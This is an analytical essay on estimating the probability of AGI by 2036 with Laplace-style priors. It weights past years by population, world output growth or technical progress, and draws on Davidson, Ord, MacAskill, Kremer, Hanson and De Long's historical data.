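| 1650 | 306; 2.3% | 140; 3.1% | 127; 3.2% |
| 5000 BC | 6,956; 0.22% | 426; 2.0% | 144; 3.1% |
| 200,000 years ago | About 200,000; 0.008% | 760; 1.4% | 144; 3.1% |

With the fast decline, the years before 1956 add up to at most about 144 weighted trials, however far back the count goes. A forecaster using these weights doesn't need to decide whether people began trying to automate their work in 5000 BC or when our species first appeared. With the slow decline, the total has no limit. Each tenfold increase in the length of the history adds about 230 weighted trials, so the start time still matters, though much less than with constant weights.

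Repeating the forecast from 5000 BC is a useful check on any proposed weights. The slow decline gives a 29% chance of AGI before AD 1, which is still absurd. The fast decline gives less than one in a million, but it also gives about a one in three chance of AGI before 1956, most of it after 1650. That seems much too high, since nobody had a digital computer until the last decade or so of that period. Weights can therefore make the start time irrelevant and still assign too much probability to past years.

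### The most influential time in history

In 2019, two philosophers argued about a constant chance per century for a different kind of event. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, William MacAskill (2019) asked whether someone who cares mainly about the very long-run future could do more good with the same resources now than at any other time. He thought this was very unlikely.

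MacAskill gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting until stars stop forming, which might be in about a trillion years. That gives an expected future of one million centuries. If each is equally likely to be the most influential, ours has a 1 in a million chance. If the most influential century must fall in the first tenth of that time, the chance rises to 1 in 100,000. He calculated that raising it to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10,000 times more likely if ours is the most influential century than if it isn't. He doubted that informal arguments about AI or the risk of extinction could be that strong.

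In March 2020 he added a correction saying he had misstated this prior. He had meant that if civilisation lasts n centuries, the chance of living in the most influential one is 1/n.

Toby Ord replied in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that giving every century an equal share of the probability was the wrong starting point. He was considering decisive events that can happen only once, such as human extinction or one set of values becoming permanent. Such an event can happen in a late century only if it did not happen in any earlier one. If its chance of happening in each century, given that it has not happened yet, is constant, then it is more likely to happen in any given century than in a later one. With a 1% chance per century, the probability that it happens in the first century is 1%, but the probability for the hundredth is only 0.37%.

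Since nobody knows the chance per century, Ord estimated it with Laplace's rule. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives a 1 in 2,002 chance that the event happens this century. That is about 500 times MacAskill's figure of 1 in a million. Ord preferred to assume half a virtual success instead of one, which halves the chance to about 1 in 4,000.

MacAskill replied that Ord had changed the question, which was about the *most* influential time, and that Laplace's rule works badly for superlatives. Under this rule, the first person ever to live would have a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. If only three people ever lived, their chances would add up to 3/4, although one of them must be the strongest. Ord agreed that he would not use the rule for superlatives in general, only where an early event rules out later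 ones or where the future population is radically uncertain. Another reader illustrated the difference by contrasting the first year in which someone is named Steve with the year that has the most Steves.

The arrival of AGI would be the first event of its kind, so Ord's reasoning applies to it, and so does the problem he ran into. If the chance per century is constant, the event should probably have happened long ago. Ord acknowledged that Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of 2,000 centuries passing without it, which he thought "reflects poorly on the prior" without quite ruling it out. MacAskill suggested that such a long wait should move a forecaster strongly towards a very low chance per century, and Ord accepted that this might weaken or even remove his case for a much higher probability than MacAskill's.

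This is the same difficulty as with the forecast of AGI by 4700 BC, and it also affects forecasts of other firsts. One commenter pointed out that MacAskill's equal shares would have made humans very unlikely to reach the Moon within their first million years, while priors like Ord's would have made them very unlikely to take so long.

To address part of the problem, Ord suggested asking over what period one would have expected an even chance of the event, then using Laplace's rule only to update from that estimate. Davidson's first-trial probability serves much the same purpose. But even with such an estimate, the 5000 BC forecaster in Ord's example would have needed a different way of counting time, because no single period can suit both the Bronze Age and the present.

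He had proposed such a clock in his first reply. It measures history in lives instead of centuries and "ticks as each lifetime ends". Ord assumed that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance for the present century from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with half a virtual success. In the notation above, he chose a w(t) under which the present century counts for about a hundred times as much as an average one. This also makes the long wait less surprising. If one trial consists of as many lives as there are people alive today, only about 20 trials have passed, and Laplace's rule gives about a 1 in 21 chance that none of them succeeds.

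MacAskill agreed that there was a strong case for counting people, but Laplace's rule still did not convince him. He objected that the answer depends heavily on whether the count starts with the information age, the industrial revolution, civilisation, our species, our genus or the first mammals. He was clearly right about counts in calendar years. Under the time-invariant rule, the chance that the event happens in the next century is about 29% if the count starts 250 years ago, 1.4% if it starts 7,000 years ago, and 0.05% if it starts 200,000 years ago. He did not change his mind later, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his subsequent work on the question concludes that we probably do not live at the most influential time.

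When another reader raised the start date, Ord conceded that a vague one is a problem for Laplace's rule. But he thought it mattered much less when counting people instead of years, because populations were so small for so long that the earliest periods add few lives to the total. Davidson's first suggestion was also to weight the years before 1956 by the number of people alive.

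## Does weighting each year by world population correct the count?

Weighting each year by population removes most of the error. Davidson reasoned that twice as many people should make about twice as much technological progress. A year in 5000 BC, when perhaps five million people were alive, therefore gets about a thousandth of the weight of a modern one. With these weights, the 6,956 years between 5000 BC and 1956 count as 168 trials, and the forecast is no longer absurd. Davidson also tried two economic measures, which he considered more relevant to technological progress but harder to estimate for ancient times.

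### From 6,956 years to 168 trials

The forecaster weights each year by dividing its world population by the average from 1956 to 2020, about 5.2 billion. The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 therefore still count as 64 trials. The year AD 1, with about 170 million people, gets a weight of 0.03, the year 1500 gets 0.08, and the year 1900 gets 0.31. The weights from 5000 BC to 1956 add up to the 168 earlier trials.

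Adding the 64 modern trials gives 232 failures by the end of 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(299 + 232 + 16), or 2.9%. The table compares Davidson's results for population weights with the two simpler counts.

| First-trial probability | From 5000 BC, every year equal | From 5000 BC, weighted by population | From 1956 only |
|---|---|---|---|
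| 1/2 | 0.23% | 6.4% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 0.22% | 4.6% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 0.22% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 0.20% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

The central forecast is about 13 times as high as when every year since 5000 BC counts equally, and about a third lower than when nothing before 1956 counts. As before, forecasts based on high first-trial probabilities change the most, with Laplace's rule now giving 6.4% instead of 20%. Davidson concluded that anyone who takes a very early start seriously has a reason to avoid the upper end of his range, which reached 9% for calendar years. Across his three weightings, the forecasts lay between 1% and 7%, or between 1% and 5% with half a virtual success.

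Moving the earlier trials into the first-trial probability turns 1/300 in 5000 BC into 1/468 in 1956, or into 1/636 with half a virtual success. (A footnote in Davidson's report multiplies the earlier trials by the number of virtual successes, where his own update rule requires dividing. The two agree when the number is 1.)

Davidson applied the population weights only to the past. His percentages match a count in which each year from 2021 to 2036 adds one trial, but if population determines a year's weight, those years should count for more. The average population over the 16 years will probably be about 8.4 billion, which gives each year a weight of about 1.6 and the whole period 26 trials. The central forecast then rises from 2.9% to 26/(299 + 232 + 26), or 4.7%. That is slightly above the 4.2% from starting in 1956, but weighting the coming years in the same way would raise the 1956 figure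 to 6.7%.

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the central forecast for its arrival in the remaining ten years is 1.8% if each year after 2020 counts as one trial, and 3.0% if every year is weighted by population.

### Rebuilding the sum

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer listed population estimates from one million BC to 1990 that are detailed enough to repeat the sum. For most of the period since 10,000 BC, he relied on an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In the next table, his estimates are joined with straight lines and divided by a modern average of 5.17 billion.

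| Period | Average population (millions) | Average weight of a year | Weighted trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC to AD 1 | 37 | 0.007 | 35 |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 204 | 0.039 | 39 |
| 1000 to 1500 | 347 | 0.067 | 34 |
| 1500 to 1800 | 595 | 0.115 | 35 |
| 1800 to 1900 | 1,209 | 0.234 | 23 |
| 1900 to 1956 | 2,036 | 0.394 | 22 |
| Total | | | 188 |

The 5,000 years before AD 1 contribute fewer trials than the thousand years after it, and more than 40% of the total comes from the years since 1500.

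The total is 20 trials higher than Davidson's. The gap may come from how he filled in the years between population estimates. Kremer estimates five million people in 5000 BC, seven million in 4000 BC and 14 million in 3000 BC. Holding each figure constant until the next one gives about 170 trials, close to Davidson's 168, while assuming a steady percentage growth rate between estimates gives 187. A slightly different set of estimates could also explain the gap.

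The population estimates are uncertain. For the years before 200 BC, McEvedy and Jones had only archaeological and anthropological evidence, while for later years they could use sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. The U.S. Census Bureau has collected several demographers' estimates, which range from 170 million to 400 million for AD 1. Using the lowest estimate for every date gives about 187 trials, and using the highest gives about 223.

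Our World in Data's *Population* (2024) uses the HYDE database for the years before 1800. An older version puts the population in 5000 BC at 18 million, more than three times Kremer's figure, and gives about 234 trials. These differences barely change the forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 2.9% with 168 earlier trials and 2.6% with 234.

### Starting with the first people

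Kremer's figures only partly support Ord's view that a vague start date matters much less when counting people. Kremer estimates the population at one million in 300,000 BC, around the time of the oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils, and at 3.3 million in 25,000 BC. Populations were tiny before 5000 BC, but the period from 300,000 BC to 5000 BC lasted more than 40 times as long as the period from 5000 BC to 1956. If we again join the estimates with straight lines, the earlier period adds about 130 trials, more than two-thirds of what the later one contributes.

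The addition lowers the central forecast for 2036 from 2.8% to 2.3%. If every year since 300,000 BC counted equally, the forecast would be about 0.005%. With population weights, a forecaster still has to choose a start time, but a poor choice distorts the forecast far less.

Estimates of early population are uncertain. If the population averaged only 300,000 until 25,000 BC, prehistory adds about 30 trials instead of 130. Kremer's series begins a million years ago with *Homo erectus*, because that species made tools. Starting there adds another 76 trials and lowers the forecast to 2.1%.

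### Why more people might make faster progress

Kremer wanted to explain why the world's population grew so slowly for so long and then so quickly. He began with a property of ideas, which is that inventing the plough costs the same whether ten people use it or ten million. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and in time everybody can use all of them. Kremer therefore assumed that technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people:

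growth rate of A = gP.

A is the level of technology, P is the population and g is the research productivity of one person.

His second assumption came from Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations grow until they reach the limit of what the land can support. Kremer wrote total output as AP^c, where c is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed and each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is then A/P^(1−c). If the population always adjusts to keep output per person at subsistence level, P^(1−c) must grow at the same rate as A. The growth rate of the population is therefore

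(growth rate of A)/(1 − c) = gP/(1 − c).

Under ordinary exponential growth, a population grows by the same percentage every year. In Kremer's model, the percentage itself doubles whenever the population doubles.

The model fits most of the record. World population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, 0.04% a year from then until AD 1, 0.07% a year between AD 1 and 1600, and 2% a year in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, Kremer found that each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth, and that population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. He also estimated which power of population best predicts its growth rate, and got values from 0.91 to 1.43, where 1 means exact proportionality. He advised readers not to trust these estimates too far.

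This is weaker support for Davidson's weights than it seems. Kremer had no direct measure of technology over this period and inferred it from population growth, which works only while people live near subsistence. Since the 1960s, population growth has slowed even though the population is larger than ever. Kremer attributes this to people having fewer children once they become rich enough. Productivity statistics for the decades after the Second World War also don't show the acceleration that his simplest model predicts, perhaps because research becomes harder as technology advances.

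### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test compares places instead of periods. Around 10,000 BC, as the last ice age ended, rising seas flooded the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. The people in these regions then had almost no contact with each other until about 1500. If the regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster technologically.

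By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculated that the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, or one time in 120 with Flinders Island included.

He also used the model to predict each region's population density in 1500, after choosing the value of g/(1 − c) that gives the correct density for the Old World.

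| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population in 1500 | People per km² | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The predictions for Australia and Tasmania are good, but the Americas had more than six times the predicted density. The fitted value of g/(1 − c) is also about six times the value implied by world population growth over time. Kremer could reduce the error for the Americas by assuming that more people were alive in 10,000 BC and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, which raises the prediction to about 0.2.

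With four or five regions, we can't separate the effect of population from the effects of other things that come with more land, such as more species of plants and animals to domesticate. The odds of one in 24 are evidence against chance, but not against these other explanations.

### Toolkits and population size

Tasmania has become a test case in a dispute about whether small populations also lose technology. Tasmanians lived in isolation for 10,000 years, the longest such period known, according to Jared Diamond's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* (Discover, 1993), which Kremer used. During that time they stopped making bone tools. One theory is that people learn by imitating the most skilled person in their group, and a small group has fewer outstanding people to imitate.

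In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Two earlier tests had found no effect of population, but they covered groups on continents, whose contact with their neighbours was unknown. Kline and Boyd instead compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island populations around the time Europeans first arrived, counting each group's tools and the parts in each tool. For example, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part and a baited bamboo crab trap has 16, according to a newspaper column by the science writer Matt Ridley.

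The larger populations had more tools, and more complicated ones. Hawaii had 275,000 people and, by Ridley's account, seven times as many tools as one of the smaller groups. But it had more than ten times as many people as any other group, so the number of tools grew less than proportionally with population. Kline and Boyd also measured how many tools a society had at one moment, whereas a forecaster needs to know how quickly people invent things. Hawaii's larger toolkit could reflect faster invention, fewer losses or both.

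Other researchers have reached conflicting results, sometimes from the same cases. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) concludes that neither the Tasmanian record nor the fishing tools of Oceania support the theory. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports that, among 40 farming and herding groups, those with larger populations had more tools and more complicated ones.

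The evidence from hunter-gatherers is less favourable. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) cites several surveys in which risk, such as that of running out of food, predicted toolkit complexity better than population density did. It also quotes a count by Mark Collard's group, in which more than two-thirds of all tests failed to support the population theory.

Collard, who had led the study of farmers and herders, also co-wrote two critiques of the theory. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) argues that the archaeological record does not fit the models. According to Leiden University's summary, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), the researchers concluded that no data show that population size directly affects the rate of innovation or that modern human behaviour emerged while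 populations were growing, and that the Tasmanian record contradicts the models' predictions. *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) objects to the common practice of explaining changes in Stone Age technology by changes in population.

The critics make a good case that population size is a poor explanation for particular changes in prehistory. This has only a limited effect on Davidson's count, because about four-fifths of the trials between 5000 BC and 1956 fall after AD 1. His weighting also assumes only that population rises roughly in step with progress, not that it causes progress.

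The forecast is more sensitive to how closely yearly progress follows population. The next table recalculates the trials from Kremer's estimates, assuming that yearly progress is proportional to different powers of the population. In each case, the average year from 1956 to 2020 again has a weight of 1.

| Yearly progress is proportional to | Trials from 5000 BC to 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2036, first-trial probability 1/300 |
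|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same every year) | 6,956 | 0.22% |
| The square root of population | About 890 | 1.3% |
| Population | About 190 | 2.8% |
| The square of population | About 20 | 4.0% |

A square-root relationship would cut the central forecast by more than half. None of these critics argues that Stone Age people made progress as fast as people do today, so nobody in the dispute defends the first row.

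There are also reasons to expect a stronger relationship than Davidson assumed. Kremer mentions the economist Simon Kuznets's view that people in larger populations are more inventive because they can specialise and have more contact with other thinkers. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models groups that develop inventions separately and migrants who combine them into new ones. In this model, small increases in population disproportionately increase the number of inventions. If this was true of real societies, ancient years should get even less weight than population weighting gives them.

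### What a headcount leaves out

Weighting by population assumes that a person in 1000 BC was as likely to advance technology as a person in 2000, although the first almost certainly couldn't read. If, for illustration, one person in ten could read before 1800 and seven in ten could from 1956 to 2020, counting only readers would cut the 143 trials before 1800 to about 20.

Using a world total also assumes that people can build on each other's discoveries. In Kremer's model, inventions can spread very slowly, but they have to spread eventually, and before 1500 hardly any crossed the oceans. Leaving out the isolated regions would change the count very little, since by Kremer's figures about 97% of people lived in the Old World in 1500. Slow communication within the Old World is a bigger problem, because an inventor who never hears of a discovery made a thousand miles away may spend years repeating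 it.

Population also doesn't capture changes in how inventive people are. Kremer expected differences in institutions to matter more than population over short periods, and to average out only over very long ones. The world had slightly more than twice as many people in 1850 as in 1650, so weighting by population counts a year of the industrial revolution as only about two years of the mid-seventeenth century.

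The most serious problem with weighting by population is that it ignores whether anyone was working on the problem. A Bronze Age farmer adds as much to the count as a computer scientist. Farming, metalworking and writing all had to come before computers, but an early step towards a technology is different from a chance of completing it. Population weighting treats every improvement to the plough as a small chance of AGI, which is why it still implies, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 in 5000 BC, that AGI had a better than one in three chance of arriving before 1956.

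### Counting the people who ask

A reader in the online discussion of Davidson's work suggested counting a different group, the people interested in when AI will arrive. The suggestion builds on Gott's rule, which treats the present as a random moment in the lifetime of whatever is being predicted. Forecasters would instead treat themselves as random members of the group of everyone who will ask the question before AGI exists. If that group is growing, most of its members live near the end of the wait, so AGI is probably closer than a count of years suggests.

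Suppose O people have asked so far, and R more will have asked by a certain date if AGI has not arrived. The chance that AGI arrives by that date is then R/(O + R), by the same reasoning as in Gott's rule. If the total who have asked doubles every ten years, there is an even chance of AGI within the next ten. The total would roughly triple in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, which gives a 67% chance. Applying Gott's rule to calendar years, with a 1956 start, gives 20% for the same period.

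This forecast never falls as failures accumulate. With the same doubling time, a forecaster in 1970 would have given AGI an even chance by 1980, and a forecaster in 1980 would have given it an even chance by 1990. The method can therefore be wrong in almost every decade, although a defender can answer that half of the people who use it will be right, because half of all the people who ever ask will live within one doubling of the end. On this view, the mistaken forecasts come mostly from the early decades, when few people were asking.

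Weighting by contributors differs from weighting by observers because contributors affect when the technology arrives. A year of work by a thousand researchers has some chance of success, and if they fail, that is evidence that the problem is hard. Observers need not have any effect. If a million students wrote essays about when AGI will arrive, there would be many more observers, but AGI would be no closer. The number of observers matters only if forecasters are right to regard themselves as random members of that group, and the result depends on who belongs to it. The group could include everyone who has wondered about thinking machines or only people who have tried to estimate a date.

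Interest in the question also depends on what AI systems can do, and Davidson deliberately excluded that kind of evidence. If more people are asking because the technology has improved, a forecaster can learn more by examining the improvement itself. An increase that comes from the subject becoming fashionable is not evidence of how close AGI is.

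## Does weighting by economic growth or technical progress do better?

Davidson's two economic measures give almost the same forecasts as population, although they spread the trials very differently over the past. The years from 5000 BC to 1956 count as 220 trials when weighted by world economic growth, 139 when weighted by technical progress, and 168 when weighted by population. All three weightings also have the fault of giving AGI roughly a one in three chance of arriving before anyone was trying to build it.

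### Growth and progress as weights

For economic growth, Davidson weights each year by the percentage increase in gross world product (GWP), the world's total annual economic output. For technical progress, he uses the percentage increase in French output per person. In many standard economic models, technology and output per person grow at the same rate in the long run, so growth in output per person in a country that uses the best available methods roughly indicates how fast those methods are improving. Davidson chooses France because it has usable data and was close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. As with population, he scales the weights so that the average year from 1956 to 2020 counts as one trial.

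| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, weighted by economic growth | AGI by 2036, weighted by technical progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| 1/100 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 1/300 | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Population weighting gives 2.9% in the central case, between the two. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the central forecasts for the remaining ten years are 1.7% with growth weights and 1.9% with progress weights.

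Davidson ranked technical progress as the most relevant measure and population as the least relevant. Davidson reversed this order for reliability and left readers to choose which measure to use.

Davidson again applied the weights only to the past. If they were extended to the future and French output per person grew at half its post-1956 average until 2036, the 16 years would count as only eight trials, and the central forecast would fall from 3.1% to 1.6%. Slow growth in France is little reason to halve the chance that somebody in the world builds AGI. French income is a poor proxy for technology over 16 years, even if it may be a tolerable one over thousands.

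### Percentage growth and logarithms

Weighting by percentage growth has a mathematical shortcut. When output grows by a small percentage, its natural logarithm rises by almost exactly that percentage, so adding up the growth of every year gives the total rise in the logarithm. Dividing by the modern average turns this into trials:

trials before 1956 = ln(GWP in 1956 / GWP at the start) / (average annual growth since 1956).

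Brad De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) provides figures for checking Davidson's count. It puts world output in 5000 BC at $0.51 billion, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. Interpolating between its estimates for 1955 and 1960 gives about $5,690 billion for 1956. Output had therefore grown about 11,000-fold by then, which has a natural logarithm of 9.32. From 1956 to 2000, where the series ends, growth averaged 4.49% a year. Dividing 9.32 by 0.0449 gives 208 trials, close to Davidson's 220.

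De Long's preferred series includes a large adjustment for new kinds of goods. He estimated that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on things that did not exist in 1800, so he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by four. Without the adjustment, the count is 217. The adjustment makes little difference because it raises growth both before and after 1956. A third version of De Long's series assumes that output per person was constant before 1500 and gives a count of 205.

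This method counts every doubling of the economy as the same number of trials, about 15 on De Long's preferred figures. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on his estimates without the new-goods adjustment, the first doubling after the start of the Christian era took about 1,000 years, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. A growth-weighted count treats those two periods as equal opportunities to invent AGI.

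The start time matters even less than it does with population weights. Moving it from 5000 BC to 300,000 BC adds only about 38 trials, because world output grew less than sixfold in that time. The central forecast falls from 2.7% to 2.6%.

### Where the trials fall

A forecaster could also weight each year by world output instead of its percentage growth, which gives a very different total. The next table uses De Long's preferred series to calculate both counts, along with a third based on growth in world output per person, which is more like Davidson's French measure. The average year from 1956 to 2000 has a weight of 1, and the totals come from unrounded figures.

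| Period | Growth of GWP | Growth of world output per person | Level of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC to AD 1 | 80 | 2 | 1.2 |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 14 | 7 | 1.2 |
| 1000 to 1500 | 11 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1500 to 1800 | 24 | 13 | 1.5 |
| 1800 to 1900 | 41 | 47 | 2.4 |
| 1900 to 1956 | 37 | 41 | 7.3 |
| Total | 208 | 112 | 15 |

Weighting by GWP growth, supposedly the more relevant measure, does worse than weighting by population at keeping the probability of AGI in ancient times low. It counts the 5,000 years before AD 1 as 80 trials, compared with 35 using Kremer's population estimates. A forecaster in 5000 BC with a first-trial probability of 1/300 would therefore have given AGI a 21% chance of arriving before AD 1.

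Weighting this way does worse because an increase from a tiny base can be large in percentage terms. In De Long's figures, output doubled between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, from under one billion dollars to about 1.6 billion. That doubling counts as about 16 trials, as many as the period from 2021 to 2036 in Davidson's forecasts.

Weighting by growth in output per person gives two trials before AD 1. Davidson expected his measure, which uses French data, to understate ancient progress, because better technology then often increased the population instead of output per person. GWP growth overstates ancient progress, because output also rises when farmers clear more land and work it with existing methods. The number of trials before AD 1 ranges from 2 to 80 between the two measures, but the forecast for 2036 changes by less than half a percentage point.

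Weighting years by the level of output gives antiquity almost no weight. An average year between 5000 BC and AD 1 gets about 1/4,000 of the weight of a modern one, and half of the 15 trials fall after 1900. Including the years since 2000 would reduce the number of trials further, because they would raise the modern average. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI before 1956 is 5%, and the central forecast for 2036 is 4.1%, barely below the 4.2% from ignoring everything before 1956.

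Level weights create a problem when the forecaster applies them to the future. Suppose that world output grows by 3.7% a year from 1956 to 2036. The 16 years from 2021 then count as 57 trials, almost as many as the previous 64 years, and the central forecast rises to about 13%. The forecast rises because level weighting assumes that an economy ten times as large is ten times as likely to produce AGI in a year. With percentage weights, an economy that grows by 3.7% has the same chance whatever its size.

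History seems to lie between the two assumptions. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, David Roodman, an economist who has modelled long-run growth, reported that the growth rate of GWP since 10,000 BC has been roughly proportional to GWP to the power 0.55. If that is right, weighting by percentage growth is similar to weighting by slightly more than the square root of output.

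### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson measured historical time in doublings long before Davidson's report. According to Roodman's account of earlier work, published by Coefficient Giving, Hanson was the first to study economic output, not just population, over such a long period.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided economic history into three periods of roughly steady growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. He took De Long's series, replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, and found the best-fitting combination of exponential curves. In his preferred version, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. Under industry alone it would double every 6.3 years, but Hanson thought the world economy was still slowly moving to that rate and was actually doubling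 about every 15 years.

The three modes differed far less in doublings than in length. Hunting lasted about two million years and produced 8.9 doublings, farming lasted a few thousand years and produced 7.6, and industry had produced at least 9.2 by 2000. Hunting therefore makes up more than 99% of this history in years but about a third in doublings. Weighted this way, a year of farming counts as about 1/60 of a modern year, and a year of hunting as about 1/15,000.

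Hanson estimated when a still faster mode might begin. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have started in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting the doublings gave dates between 2067 and 2120. He concluded that if the pattern held, a transition was likely within the next century, perhaps to an economy that doubles every couple of weeks. He mentioned computers replacing most human labour as a possible cause. In a later blog post, *Flexible Law Wins*, he wrote that going by the number of doublings, the world was "already overdue for another transition."

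Davidson's rule would never lead to that conclusion, because it always lowers the estimated chance of success after a long wait. Hanson assumes instead that each mode lasts for a typical number of doublings, so the longer the current one has lasted, the sooner it should end. It is hard to tell whether there is a typical number, because the only evidence is two completed economic modes and a comparison with the growth of animal brains.

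His figures also show why doublings are a strange unit for forecasting AGI. If the economy now doubles every 15 years and each of those years is one trial, the 8.9 doublings during the hunting era equal about 134 trials. If the first trial took place two million years ago and had a 1/300 chance of success, AGI would have had a 31% chance of arriving while everyone still lived by hunting and gathering.

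Hanson suggested a different rule, in which the number of chances to discover a new growth mode might be proportional to the size of the economy. A new mode would then be likely to appear once the economy reached a certain scale. This rule weights by the level of the economy, and it would give the hunters almost no chance of discovering a new mode.

### How anyone knows the output of the ancient world

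Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so De Long inferred it from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual world population growth went with about $1,165 more output per person. He assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times and applied it to Kremer's population estimates to work out output per person before 1820.

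Estimates of ancient GWP therefore mostly track population. Between 5000 BC and 1500, De Long's population figures rise 85-fold, while output per person rises only by about a third. Population accounts for 94% of the growth in the logarithm of output. In a later version of his paper, Hanson (2000) defends inferring output from population on the grounds that people lived near subsistence until a few centuries ago, so their number is a good guide to how much they produced. That may be true, but it means that the agreement between Davidson's 168 and 220 trials only weakly confirms either figure.

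De Long's method also produces some strange movements in output. In his figures, world output falls by about a fifth between 1100 and 1300 even though the population rises from 320 million to 360 million, because population growth had stopped by 1300 and his formula implies lower income when growth is lower. Growth weighting therefore counts these two centuries as minus five trials, as though they had cancelled some earlier failures. A forecaster can set the weight of shrinking periods to zero, which adds about seven trials over the whole series.

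The main alternative is the Maddison Project, which continues the economist Angus Maddison's estimates of output per person by country and region. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, compared the two and recommended De Long's series without the new-goods adjustment. The Maddison figures are more recent and took much more work to produce, but Newberry found no reliable way to add up the regions into a world total, and the figures begin in AD 1. A French series that begins in 5000 BC must therefore assume values for its first 5,000 years, most likely that income stayed close to subsistence.

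Even after AD 1, the evidence is thin. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* notes that thousands of people compile American statistics today, while researchers may have only four or five surviving data points for every few centuries of the past. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* combines World Bank figures from 1990 onwards with growth rates from the Maddison estimates. It rounds the earlier results because the underlying data are so uncertain.

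The underlying population estimates are no more reliable. Newberry found that hardly any are independent, since researchers tend to make small changes to older figures, and many rely on McEvedy and Jones's atlas. The atlas bases its estimates for dates before 10,000 BC partly on the population density of modern gorillas. De Long similarly argues that the close agreement between long-run population estimates doesn't show that they are correct. He mentions one exception to this agreement, an estimate for around 5000 BC that is about eight times as high as the others. *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), a historian's blog post, notes that serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, and those of the Americas in 1492 by a factor of twenty.

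Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is the most thorough criticism of these series. He wanted to test Kremer's claim that growth speeds up in proportion to the size of the economy. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly accelerated around the industrial revolution, but that there is almost no evidence it was accelerating before then. He also thought that Kremer's model overstates how much of the earlier growth came from innovation.

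Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disagreed with much of this but accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are very unreliable. He pointed out that a 1.5-fold error in the population of AD 1 would be enough to remove the apparent acceleration in growth. In De Long's table, population grew by 0.04% a year in the 10,000 years before AD 1 and by 0.06% a year from then until 1500. If the true population in AD 1 was 1.5 times as high, growth was slightly slower after that date than before it. Roodman defended models of accelerating growth but conceded that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than an informal argument.

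### What a threefold error does to the count

These criticisms affect the growth-weighted total surprisingly little, because the logarithm formula uses only the output at the start, the output in 1956 and the average growth since. An error in the figure for AD 1 moves trials from one side of that date to the other (about nine trials for Christiano's factor of 1.5) but leaves the total unchanged. For the same reason, the forecast doesn't depend on whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps.

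An error in the starting figure changes the total only in proportion to the logarithm of the error. If the world of 5000 BC produced twice as much as De Long thought, the count falls by 15 trials, and if three times as much, by 24. Davidson's total is 220 trials, so a threefold error in either direction gives between 196 and 244 trials and a central forecast between 2.6% and 2.8%. Even the eightfold outlier removes only about 46 trials, which raises the forecast to 2.9%. With population weights, by contrast, tripling every estimate before AD 1 would triple the number of trials in that period, from 35 to 105.

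The modern growth rate affects the total more than any ancient figure does. If average growth since 1956 were 3% instead of 4.49%, the same 11,000-fold increase would count as 311 trials. Economists know this part of the record best, so the total is a reasonably secure measure of how much the world economy grew. The serious doubt is whether that growth gave anyone a chance of building AGI.

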